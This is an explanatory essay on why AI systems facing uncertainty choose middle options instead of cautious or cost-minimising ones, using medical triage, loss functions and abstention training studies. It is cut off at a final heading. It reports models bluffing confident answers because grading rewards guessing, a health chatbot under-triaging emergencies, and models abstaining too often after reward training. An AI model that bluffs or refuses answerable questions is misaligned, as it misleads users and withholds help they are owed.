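# When uncertain AI systems choose the middle action instead of the safe one

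## The middle action, the cautious action and the cost-minimising action

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People now ask these models to judge, for example, how urgently a patient needs care, how harmful an online post is, or how risky it would be to answer a request. The possible answers usually form an ordered scale, and the model often has too little information to place the case on it with confidence. It can then choose the answer that suits the typical case, the answer that best protects against disaster, or the answer that does the least harm on average, given how likely each possibility is and how bad each mistake would be. These answers can differ, and researchers are increasingly studying whether language models choose the typical answer when they should not.

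Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is a clear example of the problem. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service inside OpenAI's chatbot. In one case, a traveller has a single swollen calf after a long-haul journey. The cause may be a strained muscle or a blood clot that could break off and lodge in the lungs. The service had to pick one of four levels: A, monitor at home; B, see a doctor in the next few weeks; C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours; D, go to the emergency department now. The physicians who set the answer key accepted either C or D.

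On this scale, B and C are middle actions because they are near the centre of the ordered set. D is the most cautious action because it guards best against the worst outcome, whatever it costs if the calf is only strained. The modal action matches the patient's most probable state, and the median action matches the midpoint of the probability distribution. These two are often the same action, and both are often middle actions. The cost-minimising action has the lowest expected cost and may be any of the four.

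Recommending less urgent care than a patient needs is under-triage, and recommending more is over-triage. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million emergency department visits in northern California, where nurses sort patients on a five-level scale. They classed 3.3% of all visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. The under-triage rate is low even though the sorting identified only 66% of critically ill patients, because those patients are a small part of the total. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, instead calculated the rate among badly injured adults in Ontario and found that 63.5% were under-triaged. The Californian nurses gave 61% of visits the middle level, but this does not prove a bias towards it, because most of those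 patients may have belonged there.

### Two actions and one threshold

Suppose first that there are only two actions, sending the patient to the emergency department or holding back. Let p be the probability that the case is serious, cFN the cost of missing a serious case and cFP the cost of a false alarm. Sending the patient is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Holding back is a mistake only if the case is serious, so its expected cost is p × cFN. The two are equal at

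p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

and above that probability sending the patient is cheaper on average. This p* is the decision threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use this derivation to test language models, but the idea is much older. In medicine it goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their formula, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it, is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. With cFN in place of B and cFP in place of H, it is the same expression.

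The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is the cost of a missed case divided by the cost of a false alarm. Elkan (2001) showed in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the best decisions unchanged. The threshold is 0.50 at a ratio of 1 to 1, 0.25 at 3 to 1, about 0.17 at 5 to 1 and about 0.09 at 10 to 1. So at 5 to 1 the right action is to send a patient who has a 20% chance of being seriously ill, even though the patient is probably fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

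The formula does not determine the cost ratio. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no ratio is correct everywhere, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and a worried parent at midnight may reasonably weigh the errors differently. Trauma surgeons do agree on which way to err. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee recommends at most 5% under-triage and suggests that up to 35% over-triage may be acceptable. These percentages show that a sensible service over-triages on purpose, but they are not a cost ratio, because error rates also depend on how well ambulance crews can tell severe injuries from minor ones.

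Critics have also long complained that the formula fits practice badly. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that its thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the probabilities at which doctors begin treatment. They attribute the gap partly to misapplication and partly to leaving out how the individual patient weighs harms against benefits. This is a reason to be careful about which costs go into the formula, but it does not change what follows from those costs once they are chosen.

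### Four levels

With four levels, the same reasoning applies one step at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities for a patient like the traveller are 0.15 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.25 for D. C is the most probable level. It is also the median, because the running total passes one half there. Now suppose the cost is 5 for each level the choice is too low and 1 for each level it is too high.

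If the patient belongs at D, choosing C is one level too low, which adds 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to the expected cost. If the patient belongs at B, C is one level too high, which adds 0.20, and if the patient belongs at A, it is two levels too high, which adds 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. The expected cost of C is therefore 1.75. D can only be too high, and its expected cost is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.45 = 1.25. D is the right action, even though the chance that the patient belongs there is only one in four. If both kinds of error cost 1 per level, the expected cost of C falls to 0.75 while that of D stays at 1.25, so C is the right action.

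The table adds a milder patient, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05 for the four levels.

| Action | First patient, 5 to 1 | First patient, equal costs | Milder patient, 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| B: weeks | 4.65 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| D: emergency department | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.95 |

For the milder patient, the mode and the median are both B, but the right action is C. Sending this patient to the emergency department would be a mistake at 5 to 1, so always taking the most cautious action fails too.

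A shortcut explains all three columns. Moving the recommendation up one level costs 1 if the patient belongs at the current level or below, and saves the cost ratio if the patient belongs higher. The recommendation should therefore keep moving up as long as the probability that the patient belongs higher exceeds p*, which is 0.17 at a ratio of 5 to 1. The first patient has a 0.25 chance of belonging above C, so the recommendation should go up to D. The milder patient has a 0.30 chance of belonging above B but only a 0.05 chance of belonging above C, so it should stop at C. The recommendation changes to D for the first patient at a ratio of 3 to 1, where p* is 0.25, and for the milder patient only above 19 to 1.

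The shortcut also shows that the median action minimises cost for someone who minds errors in both directions equally. The modal action minimises cost if every wrong level is equally bad, however far off it is. Neither assumption suits triage very well.

The middle action can still be right for other reasons. The example treats an error of two levels as exactly twice as bad as an error of one. If harm grows faster than that, a middle action can have the lowest expected cost. Suppose A and D each have a 50% chance of being right, and an error in either direction costs the square of its distance. A and D then have an expected cost of 4.5 each, while B and C have an expected cost of 2.5 each, even though the patient certainly belongs at neither B nor C. An intermediate step may also provide information. Pauker and Kassirer later extended their model in *The threshold approach to clinical decision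 making* (1980) to include two thresholds. When the probability falls between them, the doctor should order a test before deciding on treatment. Whether a model that answers C has made an error therefore depends on the probabilities and the costs.

### Calibration and caution

Beliefs are calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Caution is a property of the rule that turns beliefs into actions. For a single choice between acting and holding back, it depends on the probability threshold for acting.

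A model can be perfectly calibrated and still choose badly. Suppose there are 100 patients like the first one and the model's probabilities are exactly right, so that 15 belong at A, 20 at B, 40 at C and 25 at D. If the model answers C every time, it tells all 25 emergency patients to wait a day or two. At 5 to 1, the total cost is 175, against 125 for sending everyone to the emergency department. Better forecasts would help only if they distinguished those 25 patients from the rest. If the available information does not allow that, the remaining fault is in the rule for choosing an answer.

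A badly calibrated model can still make the right call. For example, a model that reports 0.50 where the true frequency is 0.25 does so at a cost ratio of 5 to 1. Elkan observed that one family of simple classifiers gives probabilities that are too extreme but tends to rank cases correctly, and advised finding a suitable threshold by trial on real data. Yamin and colleagues reach a similar view in their triage study. Most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated, but a threshold fitted to expert-reviewed cases can compensate as long as the ranking of patients stays informative.

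The newsvendor problem separates the two more cleanly than triage does. A seller knows how likely each level of demand is and must choose an order in advance. When a lost sale costs more than an unsold item, the seller should order more than the average demand, by the same reasoning that sends the first patient to D. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) reports that language models' orders clustered around the mean demand of 150, even where the best order was 225. Since the exercise gives the probabilities, misjudged demand is a less natural explanation than a failure to move far enough from the average. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered slightly too much in some conditions, and the size and direction of the bias varied with the shape of the demand distribution.

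Research on doctors makes a related distinction. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, point out that rates of under-triage and over-triage reflect both a doctor's ability to tell severe injuries from minor ones and the doctor's willingness to transfer a patient when in doubt. An earlier study of 168 emergency physicians, *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, found that many were poor at telling severe injuries from minor ones, and that most also had a high threshold for transfer, which biased them towards keeping patients where they were. Thresholds measured in a test may not predict those in practice, however. Mohan and colleagues found no clear correlation between physicians' thresholds in a simulation and those in their own hospital records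 (0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.51). Their sample was small, but the result is a reason for some care with measures of caution based on written cases.

### The error patterns to look for

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the clear emergencies, and in their published reply to reviewers they named central tendency bias as a dominant failure. Yamin and colleagues attributed much of the same result to the service's implied cost ratio, the ratio that best explains its choices. These two explanations and a third, general caution, have different consequences.

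Central tendency bias is a pull of judgments inward from both ends of a scale. Aizenman, Gaff and Voudouris (2025), in *Stimulus Distribution Shapes Color and Vibrotactile Perception*, credit its discovery to Hollingworth, whose participants judged the sizes of objects as closer to the average than they were. Sadibolova and Terhune (2022), in *The Temporal Context in Bayesian Models of Interval Timing*, review the same effect in judgments of time, where people overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. The usual explanation is that an observer blends noisy evidence with knowledge of what is typical:

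estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × average

The weight w falls as the evidence gets noisier. In line with this, *A neural circuit model for human sensorimotor timing* describes a bias towards the mean that shrinks when people's measurements are more reliable. Suppose triage levels A to D are numbered 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5. At w = 0.8, a true emergency is scored 3.7 and a trivial case 1.3, and both round to the right level. At w = 0.5, the scores are 3.25 and 1.75, so the emergency becomes a C and the trivial case a B, while cases that belong at B or C stay at those levels. Language models can show the same bias towards the middle outside medicine. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this explained only a minor part of the errors they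 shared.

General caution moves every case up the scale until it reaches the top. A wrong cost ratio misplaces the threshold, which changes the action only for cases whose probability lies between the wrong threshold and the right one, and shifts them all in the same direction.

| Explanation | Belongs at A | Belongs at B or C | Belongs at D | With less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central tendency bias | too high | mostly right | too low | both ends move further inward |
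| General caution | too high | too high | right | clear and doubtful cases both stay too high |
| Cost ratio too low | right | some too low | some too low | more cases become doubtful and move down |
| Random error | too high | scattered both ways | too low | scatter grows |

The last row matters because nobody can under-triage a patient who belongs at A or over-triage one who belongs at D, so careless guessing also produces errors toward the middle at both extremes. Guessing can be distinguished from central tendency bias only at the middle levels, where guessing sends some patients home and others to the emergency department.

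A single wrong cost ratio cannot push mild cases up and emergencies down, but two different ones can. A model might tend to avoid both telling people to stay at home and telling them to go to the emergency department, as if it had a high cost ratio at the bottom of the scale and a low one at the top. Its answers would then bunch in the middle even if its probabilities were accurate. Final answers alone are therefore weak evidence about the cause. Asking the model for its probabilities separately, or varying the information while holding the costs fixed, gives a better chance of distinguishing between the explanations.

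## Theory: why training for accuracy favours typical answers

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are. When a case is uncertain, the answer with the lowest average loss depends on how the loss weights different errors. The most common losses penalise errors of the same size equally in either direction, so they favour answers that are typical of the possible cases. On an ordered scale, these answers often lie near the middle.

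### What each loss rewards

Squared error is the square of the distance between the answer and the truth. Its average equals the variance of the possible outcomes plus the squared distance between the answer and their mean, so the best answer is the mean. Absolute error is the distance itself. Moving the answer slightly toward the side with more than half of the probability reduces the average error, so the best answer is the median. Right-or-wrong scoring counts every miss as an error of 1, so the best answer is the mode, the most probable outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) discusses all three losses and notes that the mean, median and mode coincide when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

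Unequal costs need a tilted version of absolute error, which statisticians often call pinball loss. It charges q for each level the answer is too low and 1 − q for each level it is too high. If a level too low costs k times as much as a level too high, then q / (1 − q) = k, which gives

q = k / (1 + k)

The best answer is the q-quantile, the lowest level at which the running total of probability reaches q. Since q is one minus the decision threshold, this is the step-by-step rule from the previous section, counted from the bottom of the scale.

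If choosing a level too low is five times as bad as choosing a level too high, q is 0.83. The first triage patient had probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 for levels A (home) to D (emergency department). The running total at C is 0.75, which is below q, so the answer is D. For the milder patient, the running total is 0.70 at B and 0.95 at C, so the answer is C.

| Loss | Best answer | First patient | Milder patient |
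|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | 2.75, nearest to C | 2.05, nearest to B |
| Absolute error | median | C | B |
| Right or wrong | mode | C | B |
| Pinball, 5 to 1 | 0.83 quantile | D | C |

The choice of loss function can matter more than the quality of the forecast. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and forecast the true mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The distribution was so lopsided that its median was less than half its mean, and a forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but predicted the median had an error of 0.86. Gneiting quotes a warning from three economists that people asked for a "best prediction" without a definition of "best" may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other quantile. A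 triage question is ambiguous in the same way if it leaves out how harmful each kind of error would be.

### Next-token training learns the whole distribution

Language models are pretrained with a different loss, cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

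Suppose the text contains many records of patients like the first one, and they end in A, B, C and D with the frequencies above. A model that assigns those frequencies as its probabilities has an average loss of 1.32. One that puts 0.97 on C and 0.01 on each of the other levels has an average loss of 2.78, because its loss is high on the 60% of records that don't end in C.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a well-trained model should be at least roughly calibrated. If multiplying the probabilities of a whole group of answers by some factor would lower the loss, the model has not yet reached a minimum. The paper cites OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model on scores for its answers.

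Pretraining alone therefore gives little reason to expect a pull to the centre if the text reflects the world, so the pull must have another source.

### Where the pull can enter

One possibility is how a program picks an answer from the distribution. If it always takes the most probable token, the first patient gets C every time, even though the model gave D a probability of 0.25. At 5 to 1, drawing an answer at random from the distribution would be worse for this patient, because it would sometimes send them home. The average loss would be 3.26, compared with 1.75 for always answering C and 1.25 for always answering D.

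Majority-vote labels can remove minority judgments before training starts. Suppose five doctors label each case, and each independently has a 25% chance of choosing D for patients like this one. Three or more of them will choose D only about 10% of the time, so a model that learns the majority labels perfectly will give D a probability of about 0.10. That is below the 0.17 threshold at 5 to 1, while the doctors' individual rate of 25% is above it. Training on majority labels therefore changes the recommendation even though the 5 to 1 ratio is the same.

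Raters who avoid the ends of the scale have a similar effect. If they mark half of the true emergencies as C, the 0.25 falls to 0.125, again below the threshold. If they also mark half of the trivial cases as B, the labels show central tendency bias, and a calibrated model will reproduce it.

Extreme cases may also be too rare in the training data. By Bayes' rule, changing the share of emergencies multiplies every patient's odds of being an emergency by the same factor. If emergencies are 25% of real patients but 5% of training cases, a patient whose true probability of being an emergency is 0.50 gets an estimate of 0.14. Elkan gives a formula that corrects the estimate if both shares are known. He also notes that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, an older program that learns decision trees, often prunes its tree until every case falls in the common class. Rarity pulls answers toward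 the middle only if both extremes are rare. If emergencies are rare and trivial complaints are common, it pulls them toward the trivial end.

These effects may be stronger on unfamiliar cases. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks' predictions on such cases often drift towards the best constant guess, the single answer that would minimise their average loss if they gave it every time.

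### The case for the middle

A pull towards the average can be exactly what accuracy requires. Suppose severity varies among patients with variance τ² around a known average, and the evidence about each patient contains noise with variance σ². An estimate that gives weight w to the evidence and 1 − w to the average has an expected squared error of

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ²

which is lowest at w = τ² / (τ² + σ²). If both variances are 1, taking the evidence at face value gives an error of 1, and so does ignoring it and always guessing the average. An even blend of the two gives 0.5. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* uses the same weighting for human judgments, and notes that the strategy biases them towards the mean but can reduce overall error by making them more precise. The effect that Hollingworth (1910) described in *Central Tendency of Judgment* may therefore be a sign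 of good estimation.

The average that estimates shrink towards need not be the middle of the scale. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991) asked people to report the location of a dot in a circle. They spontaneously divided the circle into quadrants and misplaced dots towards a central point in each quadrant. Similarly, a sound estimate for a patient with crushing chest pain should move towards the average for such patients, which may be near the top of the triage scale. Shrinkage moves estimates towards the middle when the relevant group has an average near the middle, or when the model treats very different patients as one group.

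The gain in accuracy is also uneven. In the example with equal variances, the even blend lowers the expected error for patients whose true severity is within 1.73 standard deviations of the average and raises it for the mildest and most severe cases. If severity follows a bell curve, those cases make up about one patient in twelve. This trade-off is acceptable if all errors matter equally, but it is a poor one if errors about the sickest patients matter most.

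The best action depends on the remaining uncertainty as well as the best estimate. After the even blend, that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71. At 5 to 1, the best action is the 0.83 quantile, which lies 0.68 above the estimate. Noisier evidence should bring the estimate closer to the average, but it should also widen this margin. With no evidence, the best estimate is the average, while the best action is 0.97 above it. A model that shrinks its estimate correctly but then acts on it directly leaves out this margin.

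The newsvendor experiments seem to be an example of this mistake. *Large Language Newsvendor* reports that the models still showed ordering biases when the researchers gave them the formula for the best order. The paper attributes these biases to the models' architecture, but it compared three already trained models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B), so it cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

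### Classical remedies

Elkan recommended separating the belief from the decision by learning probabilities from the data as they are, and then calculating explicitly which action has the lowest expected cost. Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, so in a two-way choice they use an implicit threshold of 0.5. Rebalancing the training data is one way to lower the threshold. At 5 to 1, this requires keeping only one in five of the harmless cases, so that a patient with a true probability of 0.17 appears to have one of 0.50. Elkan argued, however, that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce.

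This works best when the probabilities are right. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, given enough data, thresholding a fitted probability is optimal if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best model to fit depends on the cost ratio, so the costs need to be used in training as well as in the final decision.

Another remedy is to let the system abstain. Chow (1970) described the optimum rule for this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the rule in terms of cost, so that a classifier should abstain when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. For both triage patients, the best answer has an expected cost of 1.25 at 5 to 1. If handing the case to a nurse costs 1, the model should hand over both patients. If it costs 1.5, the model should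 answer D for the first and C for the second. Chow's rule also depends on good probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Choosing a middle action is a decision, even though it can look like abstention. "See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" has the traveller with the swollen calf wait, which is dangerous if the cause is a clot. The model cannot abstain in a forced choice, so it may pick C as the closest substitute.

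### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models encourages the models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They call their proof trivial, and it cannot show how strongly the incentive affects a particular model, which depends on how far its developers optimise for such scores.

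One proposal turns Chow's rule into an exam instruction by telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.9, for example, the penalty is 9 points.

Right-or-wrong grading can cause under-triage because it favours the most probable level, wherever that level lies. It favours C for the first patient and B for the milder one, each a level below the cost-minimising action. For a patient with probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.35 for levels A to D, it favours A, although the chance of an emergency is 35% and the cost-minimising action at 5 to 1 is D. Kalai and colleagues expect bluffs to be specific, such as "September 30" when the honest answer is "Sometime in autumn". Their account therefore predicts confident answers, which will be middle ones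 only when the middle level is the most probable.

Giving credit for near misses would produce middle actions more directly. Suppose a grader accepts any answer within one level of the correct one. B then earns credit whenever A would, and also when the patient belongs at C, so A can never score better than B. Likewise, D can never score better than C. A model trained on these grades would lose no credit by never choosing A or D.

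The proposed penalty would not make a model suitably cautious in triage either. The penalty is the same for every wrong answer, so a missed clot counts no more than an unnecessary trip to hospital. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors by size.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Developers also train models on human ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters prefer familiar text and that this contributes to mode collapse, in which a model gives a narrow set of answers even when many others would do. They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. The estimated weight on familiarity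 was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may be justified, since familiar wording can be easier to follow.

If α is the weight on familiarity and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the best policy under this training is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes probable answers even more probable. Suppose raters see no difference in quality among the four triage levels and γ is 4. The first patient's probability of C then rises from 0.40 to 0.81, and the probability of D falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Familiarity matters most when raters see no difference in quality. If they do see one, for example because they mark down unsafe advice, the quality term can outweigh familiarity.

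Familiar answers are not necessarily middle ones, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked models directly to name a US state, the models repeatedly gave answers such as California and Texas, which are not in the middle of any scale. In triage, the stock advice for chest pain may well be to call an ambulance, while for a vague complaint it may be to see a doctor soon. If so, the theory predicts a middle action only for the vague complaint.

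Mode collapse is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also be too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and that training on example answers has no built-in bias toward too little or too much variety. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers with their probabilities, but this remedy has had mixed results. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), it did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. That weakens the case for the remedy but does not affect the evidence about raters.

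Some stereotyped answers happen to be central. According to *Training Language Models for Controlled Stochasticity*, the model Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and models that write multiple-choice questions often put the correct answer at option C. In the triage test, C also labels a middle action. If models also tend to favour C when they answer questions, that habit could look like a preference for moderate urgency. Shuffling the letters would distinguish the two.

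## Training experiments on what models fall back on

Researchers can test these predictions by changing only a model's training labels or rewards and checking how its answers to unfamiliar cases change. A trained model's fallback answer is the one it drifts to when the input gives it little information. The main early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are small by current standards, but later tests on other models had largely similar results.

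### The best constant guess

In 2023, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They used three losses: cross-entropy for sorting inputs into classes, squared error for predicting the reward of each possible choice, and a Gaussian loss for predicting a number and its uncertainty. They tested the networks on inputs that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects that had appeared only in photographs in training, and skin images from another country. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier and seeing how easily it could tell the test inputs from the training inputs.

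For cross-entropy, the best constant guess is the share of each label in the training data, and for squared error it is the average target value. Across the datasets and losses, the networks' outputs moved closer to this guess as the inputs became more unfamiliar. Under the Gaussian loss, the predicted uncertainty grew, which counts against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just produce smaller outputs.

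Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a learned constant, called a bias. Kang and colleagues propose that the weights respond strongly to patterns common in the training data, and that an unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks in the later layers and the biases make up most of the output. They calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess. Their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified kind of network, where whether this output matches the best constant guess depends on whether the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

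There were exceptions. Digit images altered to mislead the classifier produced stronger signals and outputs further from the constant guess. When a network estimated age from faces, blurring the images moved its predictions closer to the constant guess, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. It may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar medical case could similarly contain a detail that resembles strong evidence, which would move the model's answer away from its fallback.

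Some networks instead extend a trend far beyond the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that falling back on a constant is more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible mid-range answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found a related pattern in text prediction, where less confident predictions tended to be closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. However, the most frequent tokens are common words, so this does not imply a preference for moderate recommendations.

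### Rewards can make the fallback cautious

The fallback also depends on what the network learns to predict. Kang and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a system sorts images into ten classes or abstains. A correct class earns 1 point, a wrong class loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

For a network that learns to predict the reward for each choice, the best constant guess is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. If it picks the choice with the highest predicted reward, it falls back on abstaining. An ordinary classifier learns only from the correct labels, and "abstain" is never one of them. It falls back on the class frequencies, so it still names a class however strange the image is.

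The reward-predicting network and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting network did increasingly better than the classifier as the images became less familiar. Naming a class is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. A third system applied this threshold after being recalibrated on the unfamiliar images. The reward-predicting network came much closer to the third system's score than the ordinary classifier did.

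The same reasoning applies to triage. Suppose the four levels occur in the training cases in proportion to the first patient's probabilities. A classifier that falls back on these proportions will most often favour C, the most common level. A model that predicts the penalty for each action at 5 to 1 will fall back on D, which has the lowest average penalty. Whether the fallback is a middle action therefore depends on the mix of cases and the training objective.

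### Unfamiliar examples set a language model's fallback

A language model acquires much of its knowledge in pretraining and is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrower set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model's fallback should be the best guess for the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, rather than for the whole training set. This is because the model can build on what it already knows when it learns from familiar examples, but with unfamiliar ones it can often do little better than learn which kinds of answer usually go with such questions.

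They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They rated a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model answered it badly. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The models trained on each version both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread, while the second's approached half B and half C.

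B and C are middle letters, but the letters in this test were not ordered by severity. The result shows that the fallback follows the labels, not that the model prefers moderate answers. The same account predicts that if half the labels had been A and half D, the model would have fallen back on A and D.

A second test used open trivia questions. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of these labels on random examples, the model still said "I don't know", but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Similarly, adding urgent recommendations to random triage cases might make a model more cautious in general, but not especially cautious when it is unsure.

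Rewards had a similar effect. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averaged −1.75. On unfamiliar questions, the model did whichever scored better on average. It guessed at random when abstaining lost 3 points and abstained when abstaining lost nothing.

Fallback answers can also enter training through a reward model, which scores another model's answers. When all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, a reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether they were right or wrong. Kang and colleagues built a more conservative reward model, which tended to give unfamiliar claims low scores. When they used it to train a model to write biographies, 64% of the facts in the biographies were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model. For plot summaries, the figures were 80% and 54%. A triage model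 could similarly learn to answer too confidently from a reward model that overrates confident answers to cases it cannot judge.

### Tests since 2025

Later studies have mostly looked at abstention, because researchers can easily change the reward for it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. If r is the reward for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) / 2.

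| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B: abstains | Granite 2B: wrong | Qwen3 4B: abstains | Qwen3 4B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 50.8% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 6% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 10.3% |

The models may have behaved differently because they started with different accuracy. Before this training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 points per question. Always abstaining would earn 0.3, which is far better unless the model can pick out the questions it is likely to get right. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything would earn it 0.35. It raised this to about 0.50 by abstaining on 41% of the questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little,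 but the overall pattern is clear.

The reward did not always work. On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and it never did after training with a reward of −0.25. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, since this kind of training can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. A triage model that almost never recommends the emergency department for some kind of case might have the same problem.

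In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reward schemes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When they scored abstaining the same as a wrong answer, the models almost never abstained, as expected from the earlier argument about right-or-wrong grading. When they gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, Llama abstained on an average of 48.5% of questions across four question sets, which it answered without access to outside documents. Its rate of wrong answers fell from 53.1% before training to 20.5%, while its rate of correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%.

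However, the same reward can also make models abstain too often, which *KARL* (2026) describes as "abstention collapse". Training compares several sampled answers to each question, and in many of the groups that included an abstention, all the other answers were wrong, so abstaining was usually the best answer in the group. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) reports the opposite failure. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce models' refusals to answer unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%, but making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored them.

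A developer can also create a fallback by accident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to teach the model Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. A filter had removed the low-confidence examples, so nearly all of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. The model could minimise its loss by ignoring the question and always giving that figure. When trained on 729 examples at 5% and 963 at 95%, it learned to separate the two groups but not to use the range between them. In both cases, its answers were at the ends of the scale because the training labels were also there.

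### The same model before and after preference training

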